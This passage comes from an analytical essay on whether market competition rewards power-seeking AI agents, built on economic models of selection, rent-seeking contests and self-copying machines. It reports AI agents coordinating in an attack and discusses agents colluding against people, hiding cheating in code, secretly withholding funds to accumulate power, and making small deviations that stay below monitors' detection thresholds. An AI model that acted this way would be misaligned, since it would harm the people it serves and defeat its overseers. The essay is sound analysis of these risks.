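Drexler was writing about question-answering systems whose information people control. Agents in a market are harder to keep apart. They remember past deals, meet the same competitors repeatedly and can often see their prices. All of this makes collusion easier, as research on automated pricing also suggests. Many agents may also share a model. A buyer might see forty competing booking agents without knowing that thirty of them run on the same model.

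*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that OpenAI agents had coordinated in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026) put the number that did so at about 700 of some 1,200 agents running separately. This is strong evidence that agents can join forces without being asked to, but weaker evidence about how rivals would behave, because these agents all came from one developer and weren't competing for customers.

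Some futurists expect even unrelated AI systems to coordinate almost perfectly by showing each other their code and binding themselves to keep agreements. This would help prevent an evolutionary future, but it would also let the systems unite against people. Assadi is not convinced that they will be able to do this, since systems like today's may understand their own workings little better than people understand their brains. Code can also hide cheating from those who inspect it. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write software for nuclear inspections that cheated but looked honest to expert readers. The winning program could make an object with very little fissile material pass for a warhead.

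Rivals can make a deal at someone else's expense without trusting each other much. When Britain and the United States made peace in 1783, Britain ceded land where its Native American allies lived, without consulting them. The two countries remained rivals and went to war again in 1812. AI systems with different goals might also compete for decades and still agree to stop respecting human property. Hanson's shared law would do little to protect humans if the AI systems could rewrite it to protect only each other.

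On the other hand, AI systems serving different owners would have different stakes in such a deal. Some would benefit from the existing order, and an owner whose AI stayed loyal could use it to expose or resist the others. This protection is strongest when the systems come from different developers and have different training. Competition doesn't guarantee that variety. If one model is clearly the cheapest and best, vendors under pressure will build on it, so the number of independent AI systems can fall even as the number of rival products grows.

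## What survival in a market rewards

Each of the four positions depends on a view of what markets reward. Hendrycks expects them to reward agents that gather influence, while Boudry and Friederich expect them to reward agents that please their buyers. In Assadi's example of space settlers, the winners are those who use the least resources on anything except expansion, whether or not they are useful to anybody. Economists have debated similar possibilities for firms and investors since 1950, and have proved some of their answers mathematically.

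### Profit as the test of survival

Economists often assume that firms maximise profit, but critics have objected that managers lack the information and tools to do so. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, answered that a market can produce orderly results even if managers choose at random. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has filling stations. Before long, everyone still driving is on that road. An observer might credit these drivers with foresight, even though they chose the road at random.

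Alchian argued that a firm survives if it makes some profit, even if it could have made more. It only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as a runner can win a slow race. Milton Friedman made a stronger claim in 1953, which Blume and Easley (2008) quote in their survey *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*. He argued that businesses whose behaviour happens to maximise returns will prosper and expand, while others will lose resources unless outsiders keep providing more. He concluded that economists can treat the surviving firms as if they maximised profit.

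On Friedman's view, a booking agent that wastes its buyers' money by hoarding credits will lose to one that doesn't. On Alchian's view, it will lose only if somebody offers an agent that doesn't hoard. If every agent on the market hoards, the university will renew the best of them and the hoarding will survive, even if the university dislikes it.

Survival can also be due to luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the players are tied again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs will still be playing, and in each of them one player will have been ahead since the first toss. So if a few AI agents out of many thousands last for years, and most of the survivors hoard, this doesn't show that hoarding helped them.

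Competitors may copy a successful AI agent's habits even if those habits didn't cause its success. Alchian thought imitation does in markets what heredity does in biology, because firms that don't know why a rival succeeded copy whatever the successful firms have in common. For example, a vendor might copy a popular agent's tendency to hoard resources even though customers chose that agent for its price.

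Sidney Winter, an economist who helped develop the evolutionary theory of the firm, objected that selection works only if a firm keeps following the rule that made it successful and the rule keeps its advantage for long enough to matter. If a firm picks a new strategy every year, its growth won't make last year's strategy more common. AI meets the first condition unusually well, since a copied model behaves like the original. It may do worse on the second, because an advantage over this year's rivals may disappear when they release new models.

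The economist Tjalling Koopmans complained in 1957 that if natural selection is the reason to believe in profit maximisation, economists should build their theories on the selection process itself. Those who did so reached less reassuring conclusions than Friedman's. In a model that Blume and Easley published in 2002, where firms can invest only what they have earned, only profit maximisers survive, yet the economy remains inefficient. In other models, profit maximisers may not survive at all.

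### Patience and accuracy

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied investors instead of firms. In their main case, markets are complete, which means people can trade claims on every possible future event and borrow against all their future income. The investors live forever, and the economy's total income stays within fixed limits. Under these conditions, only investors' patience and the accuracy of their beliefs determine who survives.

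Economists measure patience with a discount factor, the weight someone gives to the next period compared with this one. Suppose that two investors have equally accurate beliefs and discount factors of 0.96 and 0.95. Suppose also that they have logarithmic utility, so that a 10% rise in spending is worth the same to them whether they are rich or poor. Such investors spend a fixed share of their wealth each period. The patient one spends 4% and reinvests 96%, and the other spends 5% and reinvests 95%. They earn the same returns, so each period multiplies the ratio of their wealth by

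0.96 / 0.95 ≈ 1.0105.

The ratio of the patient investor's wealth to the other investor's grows by about 1.05% a period and doubles in about 66 periods. If they start out equal, the patient investor will have two-thirds of the wealth by then and 99% after about 439 periods. The other investor's spending eventually falls towards zero, even with a permanent income, because more and more of that income goes to repay debts.

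The patient investor wins only by spending less, not by producing anything better or serving anyone well. This is a very pure form of selection for accumulation, but it's slow. If a period is a year, the first doubling takes most of a lifetime.

Accurate beliefs also help, because an investor who misjudges the odds puts too much money on events that seldom happen. Blume and Easley combine the two traits in a survival index,

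log *β* − Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*),

where *β* is the discount factor, *p* is the true probability of each event and *q* is the probability the investor gives it. The sum is zero if the investor is right about everything and grows as the beliefs get worse. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses almost everything.

A small difference in patience can make up for a modest error in beliefs, but not for a large one. Suppose the investors bet on a fair coin, and only the less patient one knows that it is fair. If the patient investor thinks heads has a 55% chance, he still wins, but the ratio now takes about 127 periods to double. At about 57%, his greater patience and the other investor's accuracy cancel out. At 60%, the ratio shrinks by about 1% a period and the accurate investor takes over.

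The market price of each bet is an average of the investors' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. If one investor ends up with nearly all the wealth, prices will reflect that investor's beliefs, including any mistaken ones.

### Risk and average returns

An investor can earn high returns on average and still lose almost everything. Suppose an investor repeatedly stakes everything on a gamble that multiplies wealth by 1.6 or by 0.5, with equal chances. The average result is a gain of 5% a round. But one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 0.8, so after ten wins and ten losses the investor has only about 11% of the original sum. De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann (1991) claimed that overconfident traders could thrive as a group even if most of them failed individually. In their survey, Blume and Easley use the difference between average returns and long-run survival to criticise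 this claim, and show that in any finite group of such traders, the group's share of wealth also eventually vanishes.

This result suggests that markets would weed out an AI agent that repeatedly risked everything to gain power. A developer could change that by pooling the results of many copies. If ten thousand copies take the same gamble independently, and the developer divides the total equally among them after each round, their combined funds grow by close to 5% a round. But pooling protects a design only from risks that its copies don't share. If one scandal would make customers abandon every copy at once, running more copies doesn't reduce that risk.

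### When investors can't bet against a mistake

Blume and Easley found that an investor with false beliefs can outcompete one with accurate beliefs when markets are incomplete, meaning that some bets are unavailable. Real markets are always incomplete. In one of their examples, two equally patient investors buy the same asset. One correctly expects it to double their money each period. The other expects it to triple their money, and so saves more. The accurate investor would like to bet against this mistake but has no way to do so. Over nine periods, the accurate investor's share of the pair's wealth falls from one-half to about 2.5%.

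Overoptimistic traders win here because they save more. The example is contrived, as Blume and Easley admit, but the missing bet has a plausible counterpart in AI. Suppose a company overestimates the value of computing power and puts all its revenue into data centres. Its better-informed rivals may be unable to profit from the error, particularly if the company is private and they can't short its shares. The company may then end up with most of the computing power despite misjudging its value.

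The result for complete markets also depends on how people value the future. In a fast-growing economy, an investor with a lower survival index can come to dominate by being more willing to postpone spending. *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences* (2011) finds that when people's attitude to risk is separate from their willingness to wait, two investors with different beliefs may both survive, or either may come to dominate. Economic theory therefore doesn't establish that the most patient investor always wins.

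### Firms that keep their earnings

Firms choose between paying their owners and keeping money in reserve. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, model this choice for a firm whose earnings are partly random and which fails if its capital runs out. They define profit as the total owners can expect to receive, with later payments counting for less. A firm that maximised its expected earnings instead would never pay its owners anything, because paying them would only shorten its life.

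A firm that maximises payouts to its owners pays nothing while its capital is below a certain level, and pays out everything above that level. An extra dollar kept above that level adds less than a dollar to the firm's value, so the owners are better off taking it. The reserve therefore never grows past that level, and sooner or later a long enough run of losses uses it up. Dutta and Radner prove that such a firm fails in finite time with probability 1.

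Many other policies give a firm some chance of lasting forever. In the simplest case, a firm earns *m* a year on average, pays its owners a steady *w*, starts with capital *y*, and has earnings with a yearly variance of *v*. If *m* is greater than *w*, its chance of never failing is

1 − e^(−2(*m* − *w*)*y*/*v*).

Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million, and pays out $6 million a year. If it starts with $50 million, it has a 63% chance of surviving forever. If it starts with $150 million, the chance is 95%. If it starts with $50 million but pays out nothing, the chance is 92%.

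In this formula, an extra million dollars earned from satisfied customers improves the chance of survival exactly as much as a million withheld from the owners. Better service and lower costs raise *m*, and accumulating money instead of paying it to the owners lowers *w*. The market rewards all three, but a firm with poor service and high costs has little to accumulate.

Dutta and Radner argue that a very productive firm can hold back more money than it needs to and still attract investors, because it can pay the going rate of return and have some left over. If new firms of enough different kinds keep entering the market, nearly all the survivors will eventually be firms that don't maximise payouts.

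"Eventually" may mean a very long time. Suppose ten payout-maximising firms enter each year and last 20 years on average, so about 200 exist at any time. Suppose one firm that will never fail also enters each year. After 1,000 years, the payout maximisers will still make up about a sixth of the two groups combined. The larger group also may not hold most of the wealth. Dutta and Radner mention a 1992 model of competition for customers in which firms that aim only to survive become the great majority, but the few remaining profit maximisers come to hold most of the wealth.

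The result fails if anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, because investors then have no reason to fund a firm that keeps more than it needs. It holds if copying takes any time at all. AI models come closer to this exception than most products do, because a company can copy an open-weight model in hours, but it can't copy a data centre or a rival's customers so quickly. Investors should therefore have the most power to demand payouts from companies that only resell a freely available model, and the least over companies that control scarce computing power.

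### From reinvestment to power-seeking

These theorems support the claim that markets can favour those who accumulate. Money is a form of power, and under the stated conditions, someone who reinvests more will eventually have more of it. This supports Assadi's fear of a future that belongs to whoever spends least on living well. It also gives people who want to keep their influence a reason to save, which Christiano's strategy-stealing argument requires them to do.

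But the investors and firms in these models accumulate lawfully. Every trade is voluntary, everyone pays what they owe, and nobody has an overseer to escape, so the models don't show that markets select for deception or for resisting control. Selection for accurate beliefs also doesn't make anyone honest, because an investor profits from knowing the truth whether or not they share it.

An AI system that reinvests because its principal told it to isn't seeking power itself. But if a university told the agent managing its endowment to spend 5% a year on scholarships, and the agent secretly spent only 4%, the agent would be seeking power. The funds it controlled would slowly outgrow those managed by an honest agent.

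The spread condition shows how much oversight would cancel this advantage. With *s* at 1.05%, overseers could stop the growth by removing slightly more than 1.04% of such agents each year, along with the money they withheld. An agent that secretly spent nothing would have an advantage of about 5.3%, so overseers would have to remove more than 5% of such agents a year. Ordinary accounting might well achieve either rate, since an auditor can check whether the scholarships were paid. An agent that hid influence where auditors don't look would be harder to stop, but these theorems give no reason to think that hidden influence grows like invested money.

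They also contain no customers who choose between AI systems. Dutta and Radner planned to add competition for customers to their model, and their preliminary work suggested that it would guarantee neither the survival nor the failure of profit maximisers.

### What stops accumulation

Taxes can limit the advantage of patience, depending on how governments spend the money. If a government takes 2% of both investors' wealth each year and spends it elsewhere, the ratio of the patient investor's wealth to the other's grows as before. But if it divides the money equally between them, and neither changes the fraction they spend, the patient investor's share of their combined wealth settles at about 62%. Kulveit and colleagues' proposal to tax automated firms progressively could have a stronger effect, because it would take a larger share from the firms that had accumulated the most.

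A payout rule removes the advantage. American law requires private foundations to distribute roughly 5% of their assets each year. Under such a rule, the patient investor in the example would have to spend as much as the other, and the ratio of their wealth would stay constant. In Dutta and Radner's model, a company forced to pay out everything above a fixed reserve would be certain to fail eventually. Governments that want to limit accumulation without causing bankruptcies would have to let companies keep larger reserves as they grow.

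Shareholders can also force payouts by threatening to replace managers who hoard. Dutta and Radner expect this threat to reduce hoarding but not necessarily end it, because takeovers are expensive. The threat would be weaker at an AI company whose founders control most of the votes.

Limits on borrowing protect less patient people, since those who can't pledge their future wages can't lose them to creditors. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) analyses borrowing limits and transaction costs as possible restrictions on trade among people who disagree about the future. But such restrictions can also stop well-informed investors from betting against a company that is accumulating by mistake.

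The selection that the theorems describe takes much longer than a human lifetime. Over 30 years, the investor with a discount factor of 0.96 gains only about 37% on the other, and heirs may spend the money faster. Companies and foundations can last much longer. So could an AI system with its own accounts, although a model that its developer replaces every year accumulates nothing unless its successor inherits the accounts. Faster software wouldn't speed up the selection much. If one investor spends 4% of their wealth a year and another spends 5%, the ratio of the first investor's wealth to the second's grows by 1.05% a year, even if both trade a thousand times a second.

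Outside funding can erase a lead that a company built over decades of saving, because a rival half its size can catch up as soon as it raises enough money to double. Outside funding can also rescue a company that paid out too much. Dutta and Radner note that payout-maximising firms can survive if investors refinance them after every crisis, though not if each rescue costs more than the last. Accumulation should therefore matter most in markets where newcomers can't easily raise money. An established firm in such a market may also have the power to damage its competitors. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* shows that a firm with this power can outlast profit maximisers by giving up some of its own profit to hurt them more.

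## How the number of rivals changes the reward for power

Schaffer's result applies to firms with market power, and a firm with more rivals usually has less of it. More rivals might therefore make it less worthwhile to damage a competitor or to spend money on gaining power in other ways. Two kinds of economic model help show when this is true. In one, rivals spend money to win a prize, and each cares only about its own profit. In the other, a firm survives by doing better than its rivals, even if it loses money by doing so.

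### Competing for one prize

Suppose a government plans to give one company the exclusive right to allocate computing time at all of the country's universities. The right is worth $100 million, and vendors of booking agents compete for it by lobbying. Each vendor's chance of winning equals its share of the total spent on lobbying, and the losers get nothing back. The economist Gordon Tullock proposed this kind of contest in 1980, and *Is it really Overdissipation?* (Leininger, 2019) restates the solution.

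If a vendor spends *x*, the others together spend *S*, and the prize is *V*, the vendor's expected profit is

*xV*/(*x* + *S*) − *x*.

An extra dollar of lobbying raises a vendor's expected winnings by *SV*/(*x* + *S*)² dollars, so the vendor keeps spending until that gain falls to one dollar. When *n* identical vendors all do this, each spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*².

| Vendors | Each spends ($ million) | All spend ($ million) | Expected profit of each ($ million) |
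|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

With more rivals, each vendor spends less on gaining power, but together they spend more. A lone vendor, however, spends nothing because it will win anyway.

It's also unclear whether a vendor with more rivals seeks power less. With one rival, it can expect to win $50 million and spends $25 million on lobbying. With nine rivals, it can expect to win $10 million and spends $9 million. If vendors' budgets are roughly in line with their expected winnings, each vendor in a crowded contest spends fewer dollars on gaining power but a larger share of its budget.

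*Efficient rents 2 free entry and efficient rent seeking* argues against treating the number of contestants as fixed, since people decide whether to enter. Suppose it costs $4 million to enter the contest for the computing contract. Vendors will enter until there are five, when each expects to have $4 million left after lobbying, just enough to cover entry. Together they spend $80 million on lobbying and $20 million on entry. If entry costs only $1 million, ten vendors enter, and they spend $90 million on lobbying and $10 million on entry. The total is $100 million in both cases, but more of it goes to lobbying when entry is cheaper.

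A few rivals can also spend nearly as much as the prize is worth if they act one after another. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) finds this for contests in which later contestants see what earlier ones spent. Two vendors would spend the same amount whether they acted in turn or at once. Three vendors acting in turn would spend about $79 million in total, and four would spend about $91 million, slightly more than ten vendors acting at once. AI companies often announce their investments before their competitors commit to their own, so the number of companies may understate how hard they compete.

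### When small leads become decisive

In the lobbying contest, a vendor that does 60% of the spending has a 60% chance of winning. Tullock's general formula raises each vendor's spending to a power *r* before comparing the results, so a higher *r* makes a lead in spending count for more. The same vendor has a 69% chance if *r* is 2 and an 88% chance if *r* is 5.

Leininger explains that each vendor now spends *rV*(*n* − 1)/*n*², as long as *r* is no greater than *n*/(*n* − 1). With two vendors and an *r* of 2, each spends $50 million, and together they spend the whole value of the prize. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) shows that, in general, two or more equal rivals can expect no profit when *r* is 2 or more. Adding a third or tenth vendor then doesn't change expected total spending, so the important question is whether the leading vendor has any equal.

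In the extreme case, whoever spends most is certain to win. If a vendor settled on a fixed sum, a rival could beat it by spending a dollar more, so vendors choose their spending unpredictably. With two vendors, each is equally likely to spend any amount from zero to $100 million. Together they spend $100 million on average, but sometimes much more. In *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1999) calculated that total spending exceeds the prize's value half the time with two contestants, and 44% of the time with a very large number.

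A lead can also be decisive because it lasts. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) models rivals that meet in a series of battles. If lucky early wins turn into a persistent advantage, the rival that is behind gets discouraged, the leader doesn't have to try as hard, and their total spending is less than the prize is worth. But if a disruption can overturn any lead, total spending approaches the full value of the prize.

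In AI, frequent changes at the top of the model rankings should keep companies spending heavily. If one company gained a lasting lead, perhaps because its models sped up its own research, its rivals might give up. Spending on the contest would then fall just as power became most concentrated, so a decline in visible rivalry is not good evidence that the danger has passed.

### Doing better than one's rivals

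The vendors in these contests lobby because they expect to profit. Schaffer instead considered firms whose survival depends on how they compare with their competitors. Suppose two firms sell the same service, and the profit on each unit is 12 minus the total number of units sold. At the usual equilibrium, where neither firm can raise its profit by changing only its own output, each sells 4 units. The profit on each unit is then 12 − 8 = 4, so each firm earns 16.

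| Firm A sells | Firm B sells | Margin per unit | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If firm A sells 6 units instead of 4, its profit falls by a quarter, but firm B's falls by half. A manager who wanted to make money would go back to selling 4. But if investors close the less profitable firm each year, firm A survives because it gave up less profit than firm B lost. Biologists call this spite, although it doesn't require ill will.

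With more rivals, a firm loses less profit from this kind of spite but also gains a smaller lead. With ten firms, each sells about 1.09 units at the usual equilibrium. If one of them sells 1.2 units, it loses about 1% of its profit and every other firm loses about 10%, so it ends up 10% ahead of them. With two firms, the spiteful firm had to lose 25% of its profit to get 50% ahead.

Suppose customers and competitors copy each design in proportion to its profit. The spiteful design then starts with an advantage *s* of 50% in the two-firm market and 10% in the ten-firm market. Under the spread condition, to stop it spreading, overseers would have to remove more than 33% of its copies each round in the smaller market, but only a little over 9% in the larger one. The advantage disappears once every firm has copied the design, because no firm then makes a profit.

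Extra output hurts every competitor, but many ways of harming a rival affect only one. Suppose all firms earn 10, and one pays 1 to sabotage another, which loses 5. With two firms, the attacker ends up with 9 and its victim with 5. With ten, the attacker has 9 and the others average about 9.4, because eight of them lost nothing. Leininger describes selection on relative success as a game of beating the average. Sabotaging one rival then gives a firm an advantage only if the damage exceeds the cost multiplied by the number of rivals, which in this example requires fewer than six firms. More competition can therefore eliminate attacks on individual rivals while leaving firms a reason to do things that hurt all their rivals, such as buying up a scarce type of chip.

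The same reasoning changes the outcome of Tullock's contest. If one of two vendors spends $50 million on lobbying and the other spends $25 million, the bigger spender has a two-thirds chance of winning and an expected profit of about $16.7 million. That is less than the $25 million it would expect if it matched its rival's spending, but more than the $8.3 million its rival now expects. Leininger shows that when selection depends on relative success, each of *n* vendors spends *rV*/*n*. If *r* is 1, two vendors spend $50 million each, which is more than a profit-seeking pair would spend. Ten vendors spend $10 million each, so the total still equals the $100 million prize.

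When small leads matter more, vendors may together spend more than the prize is worth (Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov, 2003, *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests*). With an *r* of 1.5, two vendors would spend a total of $150 million to win $100 million. *The Dark Side of the Force* studies contests that are costly to enter and finds that selection on relative success also makes entry more likely and less profitable.

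Leininger later argued that "overspending" is a misleading description when the winner takes the prize from the losers. If two vendors compete and the winner takes $100 million worth of the loser's customers, each vendor is $200 million better off winning than losing. A vendor that cares only about its own profit would then spend as much as one that cares about beating its rival. Competition for existing customers can therefore lead to the same heavy spending even if nobody ranks the vendors.

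### Copying the most successful firm

Selection on relative success can work through imitation, without any firm failing. *The evolution of walrasian behavior* (Vega-Redondo 1996, published as an article in 1997) studies a fixed number of firms that tend to copy whatever worked best and occasionally try something else. In the long run, they all produce so much that the price falls to the cost of making one more unit, as in a perfectly competitive market.

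This happens because all the firms sell at the same price. As long as they make money on each unit, the firm that sells the most earns the most, so the others copy it and the price falls. If the price drops below cost, the firm that sells the least loses the least, so the others copy that one instead. This can happen with only two firms. If one firm in the earlier example sells 6 units and the other copies it, the margin goes straight to zero. A regulator that judged competition by the number of firms would expect it to be weak, even though the firms would earn none of the profits that weak competition usually brings.

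In theory, even a tiny difference in fixed costs can upset this result, as Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007) proved in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*. A firm with slightly lower costs may be the most profitable despite a poor decision, so the others copy that decision. Alchian described this kind of mistaken imitation.

Apesteguia and colleagues then tested the theory on 45 students in groups of three. The students chose output levels for 60 rounds without knowing how the market worked, but they saw how much the others produced and earned. Cooperation would have meant 20 units each, the usual equilibrium was 30, and the competitive level was 40. The students averaged about 34 units when their costs were equal and almost 35 when one of them had a cost advantage, so the cost difference mattered much less than the theory suggested. Their profits were about 40% lower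 than they would have been at the usual equilibrium.

People don't always copy the winner, though. In *Imitation of Successful Behaviour in Cournot Markets*, Bosch-Domènech and Vriend paid students according to their profits and found them reluctant to imitate, even under time pressure and with confusing information. In another session, they paired students and paid only the one with the higher profit in each round. By the last two rounds, every student was choosing the competitive output. This is good evidence that how people are rewarded can matter more than how many rivals they have, since both students in each pair would have earned the same if they had both produced less.

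Rivals may also learn to stop harming each other. In *From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2013), people played in groups of two or three for 1,200 four-second rounds. The groups became highly competitive within 50 rounds, but by round 100 they were cutting output. They eventually cooperated to keep prices high, and the pairs did so almost fully. Players had stopped copying the most profitable rival and instead matched each other's output and kept making changes that had raised their own profits.

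A population of AI agents may not be able to make this switch if a developer does the copying for them. In *An Illustration of the Essential Difference between Individual and Social Learning*, Vriend (2000) compared two versions of a program that improves strategies by trial and selection. Output moved to the competitive level when firms learned from one another, but to the usual equilibrium when each firm learned only from its own results. A developer makes a similar choice when deciding whether to train each agent on its own record or replace the weaker agents with copies of the strongest.

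### Who gains when rivals lose

Buyers in these markets benefit when firms act out of spite. When firm A raises its output from 4 to 6, the margin that buyers pay falls from 4 to 2, and it falls to zero if firm B does the same. Selling more units at a lower price isn't power-seeking under any sensible definition.

But selection on relative success rewards anything that hurts a firm less than it hurts its rivals, and buyers often lose from such behaviour. Suppose firm A instead buys up specialised chips that firm B needs, raising B's cost per unit by 3. At the new equilibrium, A sells 5 units and B sells 2. Buyers now pay a margin of 5 over the original cost instead of 4. A earns 25 before paying for the chips, and B earns 4. A's profit rises if the chips cost less than 9. If they cost 12, A's profit falls from 16 to 13 but is still far above B's. An investor who compared the two firms would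 prefer A, even though the purchase left A, B and their customers worse off.

Sometimes there are no buyers to benefit. Schipper (2001), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extended Vega-Redondo's result to shared resources and to contests like Tullock's. For example, two universities' booking agents might share a computing cluster where every job slows down the others, so each job is worth 12 minus the number of jobs running. If each agent runs 4 jobs, the universities get 32 in total, using the same numbers as for the two firms. If each agent copies whichever one got more, the agents end up running 6 jobs each and the universities get nothing.

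Robin Hanson argues in *Competition cuts spite* that more choice protects people from those who want to hurt them. Students who can choose their teachers will avoid one who dislikes them, but a teacher whose students have no choice can safely mistreat them. He assumes that most people care more about avoiding a hostile teacher than about inflicting one on their enemies. His argument works well when the victim of the spite is also the one who chooses, but not when one university's agent hoards at the expense of other universities.

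### Rewards in different AI markets

Many AI markets reward agents for how well they serve their buyers, regardless of how other agents perform. A university satisfied with its booking agent may renew the contract even if a different agent is slightly better, so several vendors can stay in business. In such a market, an agent that spends money on harming another vendor's customers just becomes more expensive. Extra rivals make that expense harder to afford, so more competition should reduce power-seeking, provided that buyers bear its cost and can see what they are paying for.

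Rank matters more inside an AI developer. Suppose a company tests fifty versions of an agent and builds its next model from the five with the highest scores. If each version runs separately, none can affect the others' scores, and the company selects the best performers. If they share a pool of computing power, a version can also move up the ranking by taking more than it needs and slowing the others down. Testing more versions would make it pointless to sabotage any one of them, but wouldn't discourage taking from the pool. The company could remove the reward for taking more by giving each version its own fixed allowance. Investment funds that give the most money to their best-performing trading agents face a similar problem, but they can't put each agent in a separate market.

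An exclusive military contract is closer to Tullock's prize, as is a market in which nearly all customers move to the best model. Developers racing to be first may face such a prize too. In these contests, another contender raises total spending, or leaves it unchanged if a small lead is already enough to win.

The same vendor can face all of these rewards at once. The arrival of its first competitor might make its agent hoard less, because universities could then switch. But the vendor would also start lobbying for the national contract, which it could previously have won without spending anything. Governments can influence that lobbying more reliably by changing the value of the contract. In Tullock's basic contest, cutting the number of vendors from ten to two reduces total lobbying by 44% but leaves buyers with less choice. Halving the contract's value, perhaps by making it shorter, cuts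 lobbying by half and leaves all ten vendors in business.

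## Whether buyers can detect and price out self-promoting AI

Buyers can punish a vendor only for power-seeking they can detect. If a university's booking agent spends 1% of its budget on running extra copies of itself, and the university's computing bills vary by up to 10% for ordinary reasons, the university may never notice. Ely and Szentes's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) models this problem across a whole economy. It concludes that unless buyers understand AI systems perfectly, market prices can't stop self-copying systems from spreading, and that the only stable outcome leaves people with nothing to consume. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a Marginal Revolution blog post about an earlier draft, welcomed the paper as a formal model of claims that had previously lacked one.

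### An economy run by machines

In the model, a machine is a unit of hardware that runs AI software. It uses electricity to produce either more machines or goods for people. The software's only rule is to make *h* copies of the machine, then use the remaining output to make goods for people. Each copy inherits the same *h*. Production uses up the machine, so the number of machines stays constant if each makes one copy. The supply of electricity is fixed, and people decide how much each machine gets. Ely and Szentes regard this as close to a best case for humans, since people can unplug any machine.

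Suppose people can consume the most when 100 machines share the electricity. Each machine then produces two units, one copy of itself and one unit of goods. If 300 machines share the same electricity, each produces only one unit. All the output goes into replacing machines, and people consume nothing.

Firms buy the machines and the electricity, and free entry pushes their profits to zero. In the example, a firm might pay 1 for a machine and 1 for electricity, then sell the copy for 1 and the goods for 1.

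If buyers can see every machine's software, each type can have its own price. Suppose a machine makes 1.5 copies of itself and half a unit of goods. If nobody pays for the copies, its owner earns 0.5, spends 1 on electricity and would do better to unplug it. Ely and Szentes prove that some sets of prices keep the efficient economy stable in this way. But transparency alone doesn't guarantee such prices. If over-copying machines sell for as much as ordinary ones, firms have no reason to avoid them, and the machines spread even though everybody knows what they do.

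If buyers can't see the software at all, every machine sells for the same price and gets the same electricity. The type of machine that makes 1.5 copies then becomes 50% more numerous relative to the others each generation, so the efficient economy is unstable. The economy with 300 machines is stable because no machine in it has enough electricity to make more than one copy. An ordinary machine introduced there would also spend its single unit of output on replacing itself, so it would neither spread nor produce anything for people. A machine that made fewer copies so it could produce something for people would die out.

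In a third case, which Ely and Szentes consider the most realistic, buyers see a noisy signal of how many copies the seller's machine made and can pay less for machines with a suspicious signal. Ely and Szentes prove that the economy without consumption is again the only stable one, however small the noise. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe this as a stark failure of the first welfare theorem, the standard result that competitive markets leave no way to make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

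### Why small deviations spread

The signal is the number of copies plus a random error between −*a* and *a*. Ordinary machines make one copy, so their signals never exceed 1 + *a*, and a higher signal proves that a machine made too many. Buyers can then punish the over-copying type by, at most, destroying all the copies that this machine made.

A machine that makes *h* copies escapes detection if its error is at most 1 + *a* − *h*. Let *G*(*x*) be the probability that the error is no greater than *x*. The average number of copies that survive is then at least

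*h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*).

An ordinary machine leaves one copy, so over-copying machines spread whenever this expression exceeds 1. As *h* rises above 1, the machine makes more copies but is more likely to be detected. At *h* = 1, the expression equals 1 and its slope is 1 − *g*(*a*), where *g*(*a*) is the density of errors at their upper limit. If errors become steadily rarer towards that limit, so that *g*(*a*) is zero, the slope is 1 and machines that make slightly too many copies must spread.

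The table compares two kinds of noise with *a* = 0.1. With triangular noise, errors near zero are the most common, and the frequency falls linearly to zero at −0.1 and 0.1. With uniform noise, every error between −0.1 and 0.1 is equally likely. The growth factors assume that buyers destroy every copy with an impossible signal.

| Extra copies | Detection risk, triangular noise | Growth factor, triangular noise | Detection risk, uniform noise | Growth factor, uniform noise |
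|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 1.001 | 0.5% | 0.996 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.005 | 5% | 0.960 |
| 2% | 2% | 0.9996 | 10% | 0.918 |
| 5% | 12.5% | 0.919 | 25% | 0.788 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.550 | 50% | 0.550 |

With triangular noise, halving the number of extra copies halves the advantage but cuts the risk of detection to a quarter, so deviations below about 2% spread. The spread condition gives the same result if the advantage *s* is the extra copies and the removal rate *d* is the risk of detection. To stop a 1% deviation, buyers would have to remove about 1% of the AIs that have it each generation, but they catch only 0.5%. They catch 12.5% of the AIs with a 5% deviation, which is more than the 4.8% needed to stop it.

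If buyers merely pay less for suspicious machines instead of destroying them, larger deviations may spread too.

### What the theorem depends on

With uniform noise, the density at the upper limit is 5, so the slope is −4 and the growth factor is below 1 for every over-copying machine. The proof then fails, and buyers can protect the efficient economy by destroying every machine with an impossible signal. For uniform noise, the proof works only if *a* is greater than one half, which would mean very poor monitoring. This isn't a counterexample to the theorem, because Ely and Szentes assume a continuous density, and the density of uniform noise drops abruptly to zero at its limits. But it shows that their conclusion requires more than imperfect transparency. It also depends on how often the most extreme errors occur, which would be especially hard for buyers of real AI systems to measure.

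Buyers in the model are also strangely trusting. They reject a machine only if its signal would be impossible for an ordinary one, not if it would just be unlikely. The model allows *a* to be infinite, as it would be if errors followed a normal distribution. No signal would then be impossible, so buyers would accept a machine whose signal was a thousand standard deviations above the average.

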